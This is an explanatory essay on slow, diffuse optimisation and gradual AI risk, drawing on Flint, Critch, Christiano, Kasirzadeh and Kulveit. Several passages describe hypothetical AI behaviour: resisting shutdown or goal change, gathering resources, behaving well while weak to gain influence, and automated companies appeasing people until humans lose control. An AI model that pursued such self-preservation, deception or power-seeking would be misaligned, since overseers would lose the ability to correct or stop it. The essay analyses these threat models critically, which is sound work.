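# Slow, diffuse optimisation as an overlooked risk, and what it means for judging gradual harm from AI

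## Slow and diffuse optimisation: the basic ideas

Slow, diffuse optimisation is the steady movement of a society, or part of one, towards a narrow set of outcomes that nobody chose. It happens in small steps, through the actions of many people or organisations. Biologists, economists and AI researchers have all described such processes, usually under other names. The worry is that they could do a great deal of harm before anyone treats them as a danger.

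A hypothetical lender's automated system decides 10% of loan applications, and its staff decide the rest. Every quarter the system's share rises by 2 percentage points, and a committee compares it with the previous quarter's, finds a small change and does nothing. After ten years the share is 10 + (40 × 2) = 90%. A rule to investigate any rise of more than 5 points since the previous quarter would never have applied, but the same rule measured from the start would have applied in the third quarter, when the share reached 16%. The two rules differ only in the baseline, which is the past state against which the committee judges the present one.

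The example leaves open whether 90% is too much, since the system may well decide loans better than the staff did. The problem is that the committee never considers the question, and by the time somebody does, the people who knew how to judge a loan may have left. Slow harm is harm that builds up like this, in steps too small to cause alarm individually.

### Optimisation without an optimiser

The lender's share might have climbed through a run of unrelated decisions, or something might be pushing it up, in which case it would start climbing again if a manager reduced it. Alex Flint's definition of an optimising system, in *The ground of optimization*, separates these cases. Such a system tends to move from any of a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, and it keeps doing so when something disturbs it along the way.

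Flint's simplest example is a program that finds the square root of two by minimising (x² − 2)². The program takes a guess x, works out the slope 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of the slope from the guess. From a guess of 1 the slope is −4, so the next guess is 1.004, and after many steps the guess settles at 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the slope becomes 84, the next guess is 2.916, and the program heads back to the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after this kind of tampering.

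The range of starting points is always limited. For example, a negative first guess leads this program to minus the square root of two, although Flint writes that the first guess can be any number. An optimisation process is hard to deflect, but a large enough push takes the system outside that range and ends the tendency.

Many things fail the test. If you move one billiard ball while the others are still rolling, they all come to rest somewhere else. A satellite nudged into a new orbit stays there. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle but doesn't bring back water that has got out. A tree passes the test, because if you cut it at the base, it may sprout a new trunk and grow back to full size, even though no part of the tree directs the growth. Flint thinks that the vast majority of optimising systems have no central mind.

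The definition is broad enough to include a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley, so calling something an optimisation process does not by itself imply danger. Flint treats optimisation as a matter of degree, with stronger cases recovering from more kinds of disturbance. The lender could test for it by capping the system's share for a few quarters and then lifting the cap. If the share stays where the cap left it, the earlier rise was drift, like the satellite's. If the share climbs again because each automated decision costs less than a human one, an optimisation process is at work.

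Natural selection passes too, and biologists can watch it do so. Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, took 187 strains of yeast, each of which lacked a different gene and grew slowly as a result. They let four populations of each strain evolve for about 400 generations. Growth improved by 23% on average, against 5% for undamaged yeast under the same conditions. In 68% of the strains at least one of the four populations improved by disproportionately more than the undamaged yeast did. (The rest showed no such recovery in the time available, so this is a strong tendency and no more.)

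The populations recovered by many genetic routes, which all led to the same narrow target, fast growth. Two populations descended from the same damaged strain shared, on average, only 5.3% of their mutated genes. The researchers set the conditions but did not choose the mutations. Every two days they moved 0.5% of each culture to fresh medium, and cells that had divided faster had more descendants in the sample.

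Markets are made up of thinking traders, but their efficiency seems to depend less on that thinking than one might expect. Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the human traders in an experimental auction with programs that made random bids and offers. The only restriction was that the programs could not sell below their cost or buy above the good's value to them. With this restriction alone, the auction achieved close to 100% of the possible gains from trade. LiCalzi and colleagues note that human subjects in the laboratory reach similar levels, and that economists used the comparison to attribute this efficiency to the auction's rules rather than the traders' strategies.

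The result is about who ends up with the goods; economists have disputed whether prices in these simulations converge at all. The experiment also did not disturb a market halfway through, so it is better evidence that a market can work without clever participants than that it recovers from disturbance.

### Proxies

An optimisation process moves towards its own target, which may not be one that anyone would have chosen. The yeast is a mild example. Selection had favoured growth in one medium. When Szamecz and colleagues tested 237 of the evolved populations in 14 different environments, growth had improved in 52% of the combinations of population and environment but worsened in 8%.

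The gap can be wider for human institutions. In the blog post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Scott Alexander describes evolution as optimising for reproductive fitness, capitalism for money and politics for electability. People want prosperity from an economy and good government from politicians. Profit and votes are proxies for these goals, measurable stand-ins that people or institutions pursue instead.

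Pursuing a proxy can undermine the goal it stands for. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) retells what happened in Hanoi in 1902, where French colonial officials who feared the plague paid a reward for each dead rat. The corpses piled up and became a nuisance, so the officials began paying one cent for each tail instead. Soon tailless rats were running about the city, and some residents were breeding rats for the money. When the officials ended the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless rats and the rat population surged.

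In the general mechanism John and colleagues describe, a regulator has a goal and uses a proxy to decide what to reward or select. There is usually more than one way to raise the proxy, and some do nothing for the goal. A rat-catcher paid per tail can kill a rat, or cut off its tail and let it breed. The reward is the same, so officials can learn less and less from the proxy about the number of rats. This is the mechanism behind Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

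John and colleagues add that the failure is often only partial, and that the proxy diverges from the goal only where nothing counterbalances the pressure. Profit, for example, can be a decent guide to usefulness where customers can tell good products from bad ones.

Nobody has to cheat, either. In one of their cases, a social media company uses time on the platform as a proxy for entertainment. Selection acts on the videos, which have no intentions. If the platform promotes whatever holds viewers longest, videos that hold people without entertaining them will spread along with the good ones.

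Proxies are especially bad at capturing slow effects. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, points out that a proxy used to run a competition must be available during the competition, so it cannot include information about long-term outcomes. Journal editors would like to know whether a study will replicate before they accept it, but nobody knows at that point. Similarly, the lender can calculate this quarter's cost per decision, but its staff's declining ability to judge loans may take years to show up in any figure.

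### Diffuse processes

The lender's board could still cap the automated share tomorrow. But suppose every lender in the country is doing the same thing, because automated decisions are cheaper. A lender that stops will have higher costs than its rivals and may lose borrowers to them, and the national share will hardly change. This process is diffuse, meaning that many actors carry it out and removing any one of them makes little difference to the result.

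The idea comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, who describes "robust agent-agnostic processes" in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It is agent-agnostic because the group still arrives, though different people may lead at different points on the way. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the concept, explains it in terms of roles, saying that the structure of a market, such as whether it has monopolies or unions, accounts for the outcome better than any particular firm's conduct does.

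Critch also tells several versions of the same story about AI. Companies automate their managers first in one version and their engineers first in another. Banks stop playing a role in the first version but automate themselves in a third. In every version, the companies that automate less fall behind, and people lose control of the economy and eventually die out. These scenarios are invented and give no reason by themselves to expect that ending. They do show that a robust process would need what Critch calls a control loop, which is something that keeps correcting departures from the course. In his stories the loop is competitive pressure, since it removes or converts whoever holds back.

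A diffuse process can therefore survive the loss of any one participant and still stop if all of them change course together. Critch says it is sometimes easier to talk the whole group out of the restaurant than to talk one person out of going with the group. The same might be true of the lenders, since none of them would lose borrowers to a rival under a cap that binds them all. Critch also says that such processes can be good, and he endorses a proposal for market-like competition to supply regulation of AI, which he sees as an attempt to set up a robust process that would protect society.

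### Slow and diffuse are different things

A process can be slow or diffuse without being both. The single lender is slow but not diffuse, and so is the tree, which takes decades to reach its full height but is one organism. The walkers are diffuse but not slow, since they reach the restaurant in minutes. The same is true of the automated trading organisations in the fastest of Critch's stories. They number five on day 30 and have business arrangements with almost every major company by day 150, and no single one of them is responsible for the result.

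Slowness mainly makes a change hard to see, and the lender's committee could deal with that on its own by keeping the first quarter's figure on the page. No single committee's records will help with diffuseness, which mainly makes a change hard to stop. The two problems also compound each other, because when forty lenders each know their own share, it may be nobody's job to know the national share.

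### Three ways of failing to respond

People who do not respond to a harmful change may not have noticed it, may have noticed it but judged it normal, or may have judged it bad but still not acted. These three cases can look identical from outside because the share keeps rising in each.

Suppose someone shows the lender's committee a chart of the whole ten years. If the members are astonished, they had not noticed the change. If they say that computers decide loans these days, they noticed it and consider it ordinary. If they say they have disliked it for years but could not afford to be the only lender with a large staff, they noticed the change and thought it was bad, but competition kept them from resisting it.

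All of this also happens in Critch's stories. Many people do not notice how much of the economy now runs through automated bargaining. Some officials worry, but the new organisations, unlike a pandemic, appear beneficial, and governments are slow to oppose them. In another story, people ask their governments to shut the automated companies down, but the governments find no way to do it without civil war.

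People who judge a change normal may be right. A committee that reviews the error rates, costs and complaints and then decides that 90% is fine has not failed, but one that accepts 90% only because it has become familiar has. Psychologists and sociologists have two terms for this failure. Status-quo bias is a preference for the present state because it is the present state, beyond what its merits justify. Normalisation is the change by which people come to treat as ordinary something they once judged abnormal. Showing either one requires evidence about why people accept the new state, since their acceptance alone doesn't rule out that they are right.

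The remedies also differ, because a longer record helps people who have not noticed the change but does little for those who have noticed it and cannot act alone.

Three views differ on how much this should worry people. The first is that corporations and markets are already a slow kind of artificial intelligence, which pursues profit at the expense of other things people value. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) defend the second in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is that advanced AI could do its gravest harm gradually, as it replaces people in the work that now gives them influence over the economy, culture and the state. The third is that societies notice slow harms, though sometimes late, and correct them.

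## Corporations and markets as slow artificial intelligences

Some novelists, economists and political scientists think companies and markets are already a kind of artificial intelligence, but they do not all mean the same thing by this. Some say that a profit-seeking company behaves like a dangerous AI. Others say that markets and today's AI models are both tools for handling information, and neither is an agent. Both groups define their position against a well-known thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips.

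### The paperclip maximiser

A paperclip maximiser is a hypothetical AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The science fiction writer Charles Stross described it in *Dude, you broke the future!*, a 2017 talk to a hackers' congress in Germany. The machine can improve itself to pursue its goal but cannot change the goal, so it ends up trying to turn all the metal in the solar system into paperclips, whatever that does to the people who set it the task.

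A harmless goal leads to this result because some steps help with almost any goal. The machine gathers resources because more metal means more paperclips. It protects itself because it makes none if somebody switches it off, and it resists being given another goal because it would then make fewer. It also improves its own thinking, because it would make more if it were cleverer. *Feeding the Beast* (Leggett, 2021) lists these as the "drives" that the philosopher Nick Bostrom expects of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People matter to the machine only as obstacles, helpers or raw material, so it does not have to hate anyone to produce this result.

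### The likeness to a profit-seeking firm

Tim Maly's 2013 blog post *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts from a similar story. People press a button whenever an AI answers correctly, and the AI tries to get as many presses as it can. It behaves well until it has the power to kill everyone and press the button itself. Its goal was close to helping people, but not the same.

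Maly thinks we already have a slow artificial intelligence in the form of corporations. He suggests that for a long time companies made money mainly by selling people better products, so their pursuit of profit added a lot of value to the world. Then they became powerful enough to make money by reshaping the world to suit themselves. He admits that he wrote these thoughts in a hurry, and that the history of colonialism and racism makes it hard to say how much good the earlier period did.

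Stross dates the invention of AI to somewhere between 1553 and 1844, the year a British law let anyone register a company for a fee, and he calls companies "very old, very slow" AIs. Each has an overt goal, such as making beer or electric cars, and an implicit goal of earning revenue. A company can't give up the implicit goal, because without revenue it goes bust or a rival takes it over. Usually it earns the money by pursuing its overt goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings so that it can earn money without doing so.

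Stross's main example is the car. Carmakers needed roads, fuel and laws that favoured drivers, and they paid lobbyists, and sometimes bribes, to get them. Stross says the car industry alone isn't a paperclip maximiser, but that it comes closer if you include the oil companies, road builders and accident insurers. He cites the 1.25 million people who die on the roads each year as the harm done by this whole system. That figure is weaker evidence than he suggests, because people also benefit greatly from cars. The lobbying supports his view better, because a company that sells more cars by making the alternatives worse raises its revenue without improving its cars.

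In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) argues that companies resemble the AIs in stories about AI catastrophe because both lack insight, the psychological term for the ability to recognise one's own condition. The AIs in these stories can solve problems beyond any human, yet they never stop to ask whether their plan is a good idea. Company managers do have insight, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. The company presented this as disruption of the car loan industry, but most other people recognised it as predatory lending.

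Leggett explains in more detail than either of these writers why a company full of decent people would keep to so narrow a goal, and he looks to the market rather than to any one firm. Shareholders can lose only the money they put in, so most of them care only about the return, and their money goes to the companies that offer the highest. Managers have a legal duty to put shareholders' interests first, though legal scholars dispute how strict this duty is, and anyone in the company who pushes for other priorities risks their job. Companies with high returns can also raise more capital and take market share from the rest. A manager who resists can lose the job to one who doesn't, which makes this an optimisation process in Flint's sense.

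The claim is that corporations and markets, like artificial intelligences, pursue a narrow goal that resembles human good, disregard whatever that goal leaves out, face pressure to expand, and resist interference. The comparison is weakest on self-improvement. Leggett points to the growth of computing power under market pressure, but that is a change in the equipment companies use, and it is not clear that companies have become any better at thinking. Stross also concedes that real companies have several aims at once, including whatever the person currently in charge wants.

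The idea is older than these essays and does not have to be alarming. The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers (2012) thought robots were very unlikely to take over, but that people already shared the world with artificial intelligent agents, namely corporations. He concluded that society should work out what rights and responsibilities these agents ought to have.

### Markets, bureaucracies and language models as one family

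The economist Brad DeLong widens the comparison in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies* (2025). His "slow-AI" systems include markets, bureaucracies, democracies, professions and ideologies, all of which are sets of rules that process information and coordinate millions of people who will never meet. DeLong thinks that modern societies would collapse into poverty without these systems, but also that they can terrify the people caught inside them. One of his examples is the American use of body counts to measure success in Vietnam.

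*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) groups language models with institutions such as markets. A price summarises a huge number of facts about who has what and who needs it. Someone who buys tin doesn't have to know those facts and couldn't recover them from the price. A language model similarly compresses an enormous body of text into a statistical summary, from which it can generate new text. These summaries are useful because they leave things out, but the omissions also do harm. Before 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Prices may likewise omit the damage from carbon emissions unless a state adds it with a tax.

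This explains what goes wrong more exactly than the comparison with paperclips, and it fits slow harm well, because a problem can grow for years if the summary omits it. It also changes the conclusion, because Stross and Leggett treat companies and markets as agents with goals, whereas Farrell and colleagues say that people imagine agents in such systems because large impersonal arrangements are hard to think about. Farrell and colleagues think that it is a mistake to see language models as agents and that talk of superintelligence distracts people from real problems.

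A system with no intentions could still push steadily in one direction. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Henry Farrell quotes a 2010 essay by the statistician Cosma Shalizi, one of his co-authors, on how markets and bureaucracies tend to absorb more and more of the world. Shalizi calls this tendency a "drive" because he thinks "purpose" sounds too human.

It is less certain that AI models belong wholly in this family. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) presents the view sympathetically but also describes "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo made after learning from games against itself. The program estimated the chance of a human making that move at 1 in 10,000, so the move did not simply summarise human play. Farrell and colleagues could reply that they were writing about large language and image models, and that they allow for more agent-like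 systems in future. But the distinction between the two is harder to maintain when developers also train language models by trial and error and then leave them to carry out long tasks alone.

### Objections to the comparison

Scott Alexander accepts much of the comparison. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, his January 2018 reply to Chiang, he observes that the people at Facebook know that others enjoy meaningful relationships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. He expects a superintelligence to be in a similar position.

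Alexander objects to Chiang's inference from the likeness that technologists fear AI because they have projected their own ruthlessness onto it. He writes that a fusion power plant would work much as a star does, but nobody argues that stars are the real fusion plants and that we will therefore never build one. He also disputes the history, because Bostrom, at Oxford, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the theory of AI risk before Silicon Valley billionaires took an interest in it.

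This reply seems right, but it doesn't address the complaint about companies. Chiang was mainly worried about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon, and he could be right about that whether or not AI is dangerous. His one direct argument against the fear of AI is that superintelligence is so vague an idea that one could just as well imagine a kindly genie, or a mathematician absorbed in abstract theorems. The drives partly answer this, because a machine that cared only about theorems would also have a use for more computers and a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. Neither writer shows whether real AI systems would pursue any goal so single-mindedly.

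Yudkowsky objects that companies are not very superintelligent. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* sets out the argument that a company gains a lot from having many minds when the work divides well, but little when the work has to happen in a single head. Boeing can design a far better aircraft than any one of its engineers could. But a company the size of Microsoft that tried to play Go in 2010 could have picked out its best player and still not played much above that person's level. Similarly, the chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the rest of the world.

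According to the Arbital article, corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and companies often seem worse at it than their own chief executives. Companies also think no faster than their staff, and they can't redesign the brains that do most of their thinking. An AI might think much faster than people, run many copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, and improve its own methods.

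AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* reaches a similar conclusion using Bostrom's distinction between speed, quality and collective superintelligence. Companies come closest to the collective kind, but Bostrom reserves that term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

Yudkowsky also argues that there are limits to what companies are willing to do. Even tobacco companies, which long cast doubt on the harm from smoking, employ people who would refuse to be turned into paperclips. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prison. Each company also faces rivals, governments and a critical public, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff.

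These restraints are real, but they work best against harm that someone inside the company can recognise at the time. A director would refuse to approve the end of humanity, but might see no reason to refuse another 2 percentage points of automated loan decisions. The restraints also depend on the company having human staff. Stross notes that companies relied entirely on people for their first century and a half, but now keep each person only as long as software can't do the job more efficiently. Alexander's own *Ascended Economy?* (2016) considers the further step of automating corporations themselves, which would remove the people whose reluctance Yudkowsky relies on.

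Eugene Wei raised a different difficulty in *The singularity already happened*, a response to Maly. He wrote that most companies have shorter lives than people, so they probably don't last long enough to carry out a long-term plan against humanity. Stross similarly reports that the typical life of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, fell from 60 years in the 1950s to under 20. Short lifespans are a weaker objection to seeing markets, rather than single companies, as slow artificial intelligences, because a market has no plan and new firms under the same pressures replace the old ones.

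Wei also points out that destroying humanity would be bad for profits over a long enough period. Unlike a paperclip maximiser, a company needs paying customers, though in some of Critch's stories the automated companies can live largely off trade with one another.

The table compares a firm, a market and the kind of advanced AI that worries Yudkowsky. The entries for firms and AI mostly follow Arbital, and those for markets draw on Leggett and on Farrell and colleagues.

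| | Profit-seeking firm | Market | Hypothetical advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Profit, mixed with the personal concerns of managers and staff | No aim of its own, but competition favours the highest return on capital | Possibly one fixed goal, pursued without limit |
| Speed | The speed of its staff, since extra people do not make thinking faster | Prices can move quickly; investment takes months or years | Possibly too fast for people or companies to react |
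| Quality of thought | Superhuman on work that divides well; often below its best employee on strategy | Combines knowledge that nobody holds alone, but misses costs that have no price | Possibly above every human, and able to improve its own methods |
| Dependence on human staff | High, but falling with automation | Needs buyers and sellers, though they need not be clever | Possibly none |
| Openness to law | Considerable, since courts can punish managers personally, though firms also lobby | States write its rules and can tax or ban, though money influences states | Uncertain, since law may be too slow and the AI may not fear punishment |

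The last column describes a possible AI. One that falls well short of that description might be much more like a company, especially if it runs slowly, works alongside people and has an owner whom a court can fine.

### What carries over from firms to AI

The comparison can't show that advanced AI would be safe. Humanity has lived with companies for centuries, but human staff, human speed and enforceable law helped people manage them, and an advanced AI might come with none of these. The comparison also can't show that AI is a distraction, for the reason Alexander gives.

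It also does not show that companies will destroy the world. Leggett concludes that the corporate market is "almost certainly" an existential threat because it values human life only where it helps to produce a return. But he also says that states protect human welfare, though very imperfectly. His conclusion depends on the market capturing those states almost completely, and his evidence for that is weaker than his evidence for the pressure towards profit.

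The comparison still supports some more modest inferences. A long record of good behaviour is weak evidence that a system pursuing a proxy will keep behaving well, because it may start to pursue the proxy at the expense of the real goal only once it has the power to do so. Maly says this of companies, and it applies equally to an AI that earned its rewards honestly while it was weak. An advanced AI would also understand what people want, but this is little reassurance, since Facebook's employees understand it too.

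An optimiser can also interfere with the rules meant to restrain it. Stross describes two ways regulators fail. An industry may capture its regulator, often because the people who understand a technology well enough to regulate it have worked for the companies that sell it. The law may also arrive late. The European Union's rule on website cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s but took effect in 2011, after other tracking methods had spread. Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, observed in 1995 that the web went through five years of change every calendar year, which by Stross's reckoning made the rule nearly a century late.

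The same talk also gives evidence that law can restrain the pressure towards profit. Cars in the 1950s didn't have seat belts as standard, and Stross credits regulation with making modern ones much safer. Governments also banned leaded petrol and the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer, even though companies had a great deal of money at stake. The cookie rule suggests that law works less well as the technology gets faster.

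Companies are linked to AI directly as well as by analogy, because they build it and choose its targets. Stross traces many of the web's troubles to the decision, around 1995, to pay for it with advertising. Each person has only 168 hours a week in which to look at advertisements, so companies compete for attention, including the attention that threats and horrors automatically attract. The companies, which are the slow optimisers here, chose time on the platform as the goal, and their software pursues it faster than their staff could.

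### Why familiar optimisers do not look like threats

If markets do have some of the features that people fear in AI, it is odd that so few people fear markets in the same way. In *Understanding AI as a social technology*, Farrell attributes this to familiarity. He and Shalizi had compared markets and bureaucracies to shoggoths, the shapeless servants in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that rebel against their masters, and he thinks we have lived with these institutions for so long that we forget how alien they are. Familiarity can't be the whole explanation, since people who live among snakes or burglars often still fear them.

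In a 2006 newspaper essay about climate change, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert argued that people respond strongly to threats that are intentional, immoral, imminent and abrupt, and that global warming is none of these. Intention matters, he said, because human brains pay close attention to other people and their plans. Gilbert thought this was why Americans worried more about anthrax attacks, which killed almost nobody, than about influenza, which killed hundreds of thousands of people a year worldwide. Threats that seem immoral provoke anger or disgust, and imminent threats endanger people today rather than in some later decade. His example for abruptness was traffic in Los Angeles, where residents had put up with a large increase over several decades but, he thought, would have revolted had it happened in a day.

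The side effects of a market often have none of the four features Gilbert describes. Nobody intends them, they come from legal and respectable work, and they may take decades to build up. The paperclip maximiser fits Gilbert's description much better, since it is a single agent that turns on people suddenly. This may partly explain why the imaginary machine is easier to fear than the companies that supposedly resemble it. But Gilbert argued from examples, and climate change lacks all four features, so that example can't show which of them matters.

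*Human and Nature-Caused Hazards* (Michael Siegrist and Bernadette Sütterlin, 2014) reports four experiments that isolate how the cause of a harm affects people's judgement of it. Participants read about the same bad outcome, such as a given number of birds killed by oil, and learned that either people or nature had caused it. They judged it worse when people were responsible, and their feelings about the event statistically accounted for the difference. Participants also judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power when given identical information about the risks of each. People build both kinds of power plant, so human causation can't explain that result. People's existing feelings about a hazard seem to matter as well.

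Companies usually do harm as a side effect, so intention is the more relevant test. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske found across several studies that people judged a deliberate harm to be greater than an identical accidental one, even when they had to estimate the damage in money and even when they were rewarded for accuracy. The participants' desire to blame somebody accounted for the effect.

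Both sets of experiments support Gilbert's claim about intention, at least for short descriptions of harm. Neither tested a harm that thousands of companies cause together, or whether people who judged a harm more severely would do more to stop it. The results suggest that people may underrate corporate harm when nobody intended it and there is no accident to point to. They don't suggest that people overlook corporate harm in general, since oil spills are also typically caused by companies.

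People also readily find a culprit where none exists. Farrell and Shalizi write in *AI as social technology* (2026) that people have regularly treated bureaucracies, nations and even markets as intelligent agents with good or evil intentions. Maly observed in 2013 that the American left and right agreed on almost nothing except that money had corrupted politics, and that neither seemed able to do much about it. Gilbert's argument explains why a slow market harm may fail to cause alarm, but in this case people on both sides were alarmed. They had noticed the harm, thought it immoral and knew whom they blamed, and it still continued.

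## The case that AI could do its gravest harm gradually

Companies still need people as staff and customers, and much of what restrains them depends on that need. Several AI researchers think AI could do its worst damage by gradually removing that need, without any machine suddenly turning on the people who built it.

### From measurable goals to the production web

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of this argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks failure probably won't look like a malicious AI taking its creators by surprise, and he offers a two-part story instead.

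The story starts with goals that are easy to measure, such as getting Bob to vote for Alice. Someone with that goal can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether he should vote for Alice is much harder, because no quick test shows whether he decided well. Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to make people far better at persuading Bob than at helping him decide. Similarly, a police force might use AI to reduce the number of complaints it receives, and could end up suppressing complaints and hiding its failures.

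People would correct these proxies for a while. But as the systems grew more complicated, the corrections would become too difficult for people to work out, and they would hand that job to AI systems with measurable targets of their own. Christiano doubts that there would be a point at which most people agreed that something had gone wrong. Many would vaguely sense it, but they would also be getting richer, and a country that slowed down would fall behind the others. Informed people could also reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were any worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

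The second half of Christiano's story ends in sudden failure. Some AI systems may come to seek influence, and behaving well is a good way to get it while people are in charge. These systems would look harmless until society relied on so much automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a serious cyberattack might then start a chain of failures. Christiano adds that a society that handles small failures well may never see a medium-sized one, and so never get the warning that would justify an expensive response.

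The law might not help, as Critch illustrates with stories in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). In them, automated companies, which he calls the "production web", trade mostly with one another but also sell people plenty of goods at very low prices. That protects them in court, because courts in competition cases mainly consider whether a company has left consumers worse off. Even the companies' directors can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims conflict with human survival, people rely on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.

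In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a similar reason for thinking that the change would become permanent. He said that humans would eventually be unable to undo it because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AI systems, would not want it undone.

### Many small harms and a trigger

Christiano describes a slow decline that ends in a sudden breakdown, but he says little about how the first leads to the second. Kasirzadeh (2024) examines that connection in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. Existential risks are risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. Most writing about AI treats them as decisive, meaning that one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes the catastrophe. The paperclip maximiser is an example. Kasirzadeh thinks AI also poses an accumulative risk, in which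 many smaller disruptions weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse from which it never recovers. She compares this to climate change, where each emission seems minor.

She argues that small disruptions add up because societies are networks. An error in one AI system spreads to others that rely on its output, and sometimes feeds back to make the original problem worse. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens may provoke resistance, and then respond with more surveillance. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, each AI system affects only some parts of society, but the damage grows when the effects of different systems combine. Past some threshold, a small shock can change the whole network.

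Her main illustration is a thought experiment about a "perfect storm" in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made it almost impossible for people to agree on facts. Criminals break into homes through fridges and other connected devices, and use networks of these devices to attack power grids. Small laboratories develop new pathogens with the help of AI. Democratic governments watch their citizens almost as closely as authoritarian ones do, and people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth, and the world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

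Society survives all this until an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash already unstable financial markets, and riots follow. People who no longer trust any source of information obstruct attempts to restore order. Errors in AI systems spread through hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

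The attack determines when the collapse comes, but the earlier erosion is supposed to account for its severity. A healthier society might have suffered a terrible year after the same attack and then rebuilt, so an inquiry that looked only at the attack would miss most of the cause. But the scenario does not separate the two causes very well. Kasirzadeh says a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, but a simultaneous attack on three continents' power supply would be a disaster for almost any society. A smaller trigger would have made her point more convincing.

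She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a crisis can spread quickly, but weaker evidence for irreversible collapse, since most of the disrupted economies and supply chains recovered.

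In her hypothesis, societies partly recover between disruptions while becoming more fragile overall, so her diagram of accumulative risk is a zigzag. Anyone living through such a period could take each recovery as evidence that society is resilient.

### Losing influence without a collapse

Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that needs no trigger and might involve little disruption. Their case for expecting this step-by-step loss of influence, which they call gradual disempowerment, consists of six claims:

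1. Economies, states and cultures mostly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way through deliberate acts such as voting, and also because these systems can't run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
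5. Trouble in one system can spread to the others, as when companies use their wealth to change the law.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and may be unable even to keep themselves alive.

Most of the argument depends on the second claim's distinction between explicit and implicit alignment. Kulveit and colleagues call a system aligned to the extent that it satisfies what people want. Explicit alignment comes from things people do on purpose, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment comes from the system's need for people. You can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and you have the money because somebody needs your work too. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% of it for more than a century. An economy that relies this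 much on people's work and spending has to produce much of what ordinary people want, whether or not anyone intends it to.

States depend on people in similar ways. A government that lives on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them and help them prosper. It also needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. The best evidence for this part of the argument comes from rentier states, which live on oil or other non-tax income. According to Kulveit and colleagues, these governments can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal, and they become less dependent on everyone else. The comparison is imperfect, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army and ministries.

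Ideas have also needed people to survive, so an ideology that ruined the communities holding it would tend to disappear along with them. This put a rough limit on the harm it could do. AI systems that create ideas and pass them to one another might remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting would then produce the same personality even in models from other companies. The harm was small, however, and people did most of the spreading.

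Relying on one of these systems to protect people from another can leave them more dependent on the first, which Kulveit and colleagues call shifting the burden. Suppose AI replaces most workers, and the government taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. Nobody goes hungry, but citizens now depend on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. The government has less reason to be trustworthy, even though citizens need it to be more trustworthy than before.

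A government that regulates manipulative AI content gains power over culture, including what its citizens read, and it could use that power to protect itself from criticism. Giving voters more power over the state leaves the state less protected if AI has distorted what voters believe. Meanwhile, companies can spend their growing profits persuading the government and the public to accept more automation.

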